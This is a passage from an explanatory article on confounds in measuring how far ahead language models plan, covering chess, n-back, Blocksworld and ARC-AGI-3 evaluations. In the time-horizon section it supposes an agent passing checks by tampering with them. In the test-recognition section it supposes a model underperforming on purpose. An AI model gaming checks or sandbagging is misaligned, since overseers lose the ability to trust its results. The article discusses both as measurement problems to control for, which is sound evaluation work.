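| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The GPT-5 figures come from moves written as pairs of squares, and the other two rows from standard chess notation.

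Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models apply the rules of chess unreliably outside familiar positions, because the rules are the same in all three sets. But the table overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. The player to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and most moves are illegal for a player in check. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set. Check does not explain the whole increase, since illegal moves also rose from the near-familiar set to the unfamiliar one among positions without a check (from 32.7% to 51.7% for GPT-4o).

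As a better control for future work, Pleiss and colleagues suggest rare positions that could arise in a real game, matched to common ones on material and number of legal moves. For an even stricter control, an experimenter could take a well-known opening position and move one distant pawn so that the usual reply loses a piece two moves later. A model that recites the opening will play the usual reply in both versions, while one that looks two moves ahead should play something else in the altered version.

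### Doing a different task

In the n-back task, a standard test of human working memory, the subject sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. For the sequence K, F, K, the last letter matches in the 2-back task but not in the 1-back task. In an earlier study, Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that it could hold about three items, much like a person.

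In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) used the same sequences of 24 letters and had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one. This showed which task the model was performing. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
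| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

Given 2-back instructions and a complete worked example, Qwen still performed the 1-back task, naming the immediately preceding letter almost every time. When Hu and Lewis gave it short practice sequences and corrected each mistake, it never got two answers right in a row within ten attempts. Its 9% score therefore reflects a misunderstanding of the task and can't be used to estimate how many letters it could keep track of.

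Gemma began with the correct 2-back task but had drifted to the 1-back task by about halfway through the sequence. Hu and Lewis suspected that its own errors were misleading it, and tested this by writing 1-back answers into its earlier replies. The more they added, the more often Gemma went on to give 1-back answers. Adding correct 2-back answers had a much weaker effect in keeping it on the 2-back task. Because this perturbation changes the transcript but not the letters, it separates forgetting a letter from losing track of the instructions.

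Switching the teaching method to practice with feedback, which resembles how psychologists prepare human subjects, cut Llama's accuracy on the 3-back task from 93% to 62%.

N-back measures something different in language models than in people, even when the models understand the task. A person has to keep the last few letters in mind, while every letter stays in the model's context window. Llama named the right letter 57% of the time on the 10-back task, and 72% of the time when the prompt included worked examples of all the easier versions. The longer prompt changed neither the model's weights nor the letters it had to look up, so a fixed memory capacity would not explain the 15-point gain.

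### Instructions that supply the method

Debate over whether language models can plan has often centred on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one uncovered block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) ran each model once on a set of these problems and found that the models planned poorly on their own. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems helped little. A follow-up, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), concluded that the models were probably retrieving approximate plans from memory, and reported that prompting them to reason step by step was largely ineffective.

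Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, got far better results with a different prompt. Its worked examples show a search that hits dead ends, backtracks and eventually reaches the goal. In the final version, AoT+, the examples also restate the position of every block at regular intervals. The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved.

| Model | Step-by-step examples | Search examples | AoT+ |
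|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 17 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 5 |

People solve about 78% of these problems. GPT-4 could therefore find most of the plans, and its earlier failures were specific to the prompts used.

Restating the position is the most likely cause of GPT-4's jump from 45% to 82% under AoT+, which suggests that the model had been losing track of the blocks. The improvement doesn't come from longer answers, which averaged 313 tokens under AoT+ and 367 with search examples alone. The AoT+ examples also contain little expert advice, because Sel and colleagues assembled them from random pieces of failed attempts followed by a correct ending. On three other tasks, such random examples worked about as well as examples written with human hints.

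This success carries the opposite risk, that the prompt supplies the ability it is meant to detect. AoT+ has instructions for searching, for deciding when to go back and for keeping track of the blocks, which together make up much of what we mean by planning. It doesn't contain the plan for a new problem, though, and the smallest Llama model could do almost nothing with it. The result shows that GPT-4 can carry out a planning procedure, but not that it would use one when a user simply asks for a plan.

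Likewise, telling the courier dispatcher to check every address before choosing gives a fair measure of how far ahead it can plan when prompted. To estimate how far ahead it plans by default, the experimenter has to run the same pair of briefs without that instruction. An intermediate version could include worked examples from an unrelated puzzle, to test whether the model can transfer the method or only follow it where it has seen it applied.

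The prompt can also give away the answer more subtly. If a brief mentions one closed street among ten plain addresses, the model may treat the closure as important because it stands out. Adding a remark of similar length to every address, with most of the remarks irrelevant, would remove this cue.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. An agent has to work out how each game behaves by playing it, and success depends on remembering what earlier moves did. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

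Between requests, the Standard harness keeps notes that the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. The adapter also compacts long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

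Astra's 62.7% score probably doesn't mean that it can't plan through the harder games, since the same model solved nearly all of them when it kept more of its earlier work. In the lower-scoring run, its notes may have left out something it needed later, much as an agent can fail by never writing down that a customer wants a signature. The gap between the scores isn't enough to identify the cause, because the adapter both retains reasoning and compacts the conversation. Turning on one of these at a time would separate their effects.

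OpenAI had already found a similar difference with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction enabled.

Harness effects are easy to mistake for progress. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but it accounts for only about 55 of the 92 points between the reported scores. Running both models in both harnesses would show how much of the gain comes from the model, how much from the harness, and whether the newer model benefits more from retained reasoning.

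### What the score counts

Scoring rules can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the game results. In the games against a random opponent, GPT-4o won one of 30, drew 27 and lost two, for a score of 48.3%. DeepSeek-R1 won seven, drew five and forfeited 18 by breaking the rules of the test, for 31.7%. R1 ranks lower even though it won more games by checkmate and was never checkmated. GPT-4o's games averaged about 195 moves by the two sides together, out of a maximum of 200, so it mostly followed the instructions until the games reached the limit. Forfeits should count when judging how reliably a model works as an agent, but they should be reported separately when judging how far ahead it plans.

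Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of each move in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value) and gave an illegal move the maximum loss of 1,000. By this measure, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than a player choosing legal moves at random, except in familiar positions. This scoring favors the random player, which never makes an illegal move. With illegal moves excluded, GPT-5 still did no better than random in unfamiliar positions, so its failure to beat random play there doesn't depend on the penalty.

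A limit on answer length also affected one of the figures. Claude Opus 4.6 began many answers with reasoning, although the instructions asked for only a move and a brief explanation in a fixed format. On the unfamiliar positions, 200 of its 500 answers reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and those without a legal move counted as illegal. Leaving out the truncated answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. The lower figure is also unreliable, because the model probably wrote its longest answers about the hardest positions. Repeating the test with a higher limit would be better than either counting the truncated answers or leaving them out.

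The experimenters also had to choose whether to measure improvement in absolute or relative terms. More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from about 51 to 12 centipawns (77%) in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 (65%) in unfamiliar ones, so the gain in unfamiliar positions was far larger in centipawns but smaller as a percentage. Pleiss and colleagues rely on the percentages when they suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. But GPT-5's illegal moves in the unfamiliar positions also fell from 65% to 12%. Recall is unlikely to explain this, because positions with randomly placed pieces almost certainly never appeared in its training text.

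### Why a time horizon is not a planning horizon

A system with a time horizon of ten hours completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that the system plans ten hours ahead.

Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, and for every minute of human work in a task it has a chance q of making a fatal mistake. It completes a task of T minutes with probability (1 − q)ᵀ, so its time horizon is

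T₅₀ = ln 2 / −ln(1 − q)

When q is 1%, the horizon is about 69 minutes. If better training halves the rate of mistakes, the horizon doubles to about 138 minutes, even though the agent still looks only one step ahead. Learning to notice and undo mistakes would have a similar effect.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. A person may need only two minutes to choose between a bicycle and a van, but the right choice can depend on a street six stops away. Filing 500 receipts may take a whole day, even though where one receipt goes doesn't affect where the next should go. A system could file every receipt correctly and still choose the wrong vehicle.

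Planning probably helps with many long tasks, so the planning horizon and the time horizon may rise together. Measuring the time horizon can't establish whether they do, because it doesn't involve changing a distant consequence and observing an earlier choice. The experimenter would have to add that test, for example by changing a requirement that matters only in the last hour of a task and checking whether the agent's first decisions change.

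Time horizons also depend on what counts as completing a task. An agent might make 100 attempts at four-hour tasks, doing the work properly in 40, failing in 40, and passing the automatic check by tampering with it in the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if tampering counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The estimated 50% time horizon is then above, below or exactly four hours, respectively. None of these success rates measures how far ahead the agent planned. It may have tampered because it foresaw that doing the work properly would fail, or because it happened to open the file containing the check first.

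### When a model recognises a test

A model may plan more carefully when the prompt looks like an exam, in which case the test overstates how far ahead the model plans in ordinary use. A model may also perform badly on purpose if it expects a good score to have unwelcome consequences. The test then understates what the model can do, and better worked examples in the prompt may not correct this.

Some prompts make it obvious that the model is being tested. The prompt used by Pleiss and colleagues includes the words "Your performance is scored on format correctness and recommendation quality" and states that an illegal move counts as a failed attempt. These instructions are reasonable, but the experiment had no version without them, so it can't show whether they affected the play. Other signs of a test are harder to remove. A dispatcher's brief with two lettered options, ten tidy addresses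 and a single closed street looks more like a puzzle than real courier work.

To measure the effect, an experimenter can vary both the perturbation and how much the brief looks like a test. One pair of briefs would keep the tidy layout, and the other would present the same facts as a real company's messages, with typing errors and irrelevant details. If closing the street at the sixth address shifts the choice by 30 points in the tidy pair and by 5 in the realistic one, the planning horizon found in the tidy test may not apply to real deliveries.

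This result would still have two explanations, because a messy brief is also harder to read. A third pair could keep the messy text and add a line saying the task is part of an evaluation. If the shift returned to nearly 30 points, recognition of the test would be the better explanation. If it stayed near 5, the difficulty of the text probably caused the drop.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is less informative. The question suggests a test, so it belongs in a separate copy of the conversation, after the model has made its choice. A "yes" would show that the model can identify the test when asked, but not that this awareness affected its choice.

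A model may also recognise the design of a well-known experiment and recall the expected result. The two-step task, n-back and Blocksworld all appear in published papers, often with an explanation of which answer indicates planning or memory. An invented story with the same structure makes recognition less likely, and a version in which the usual answer is wrong can show whether the model is relying on that answer.

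### Confounds and controls

| Confound | False conclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The model can't play chess | Give the same information in several formats, changing one feature at a time |
| Recall | A strong reply to a known opening shows planning | Change a detail so that the usual reply loses |
| Misunderstanding | The model can hold only two or three letters | Check whether its errors are correct answers to another task |
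| Instructions | The model plans without help | Repeat the test with a plain request and with examples from another puzzle |
| Harness | A new model remembers far more than the old one | Run both models in both harnesses |
| Scoring | The model with the lower total is worse at planning | Report forfeits, cut-off answers and tampering separately |
| Task length | A ten-hour time horizon means planning ten hours ahead | Change a late requirement and observe the first decisions |
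| Recognising a test | The model looks equally far ahead in ordinary use | Repeat the perturbation in realistic briefs, with and without a notice that it is a test |
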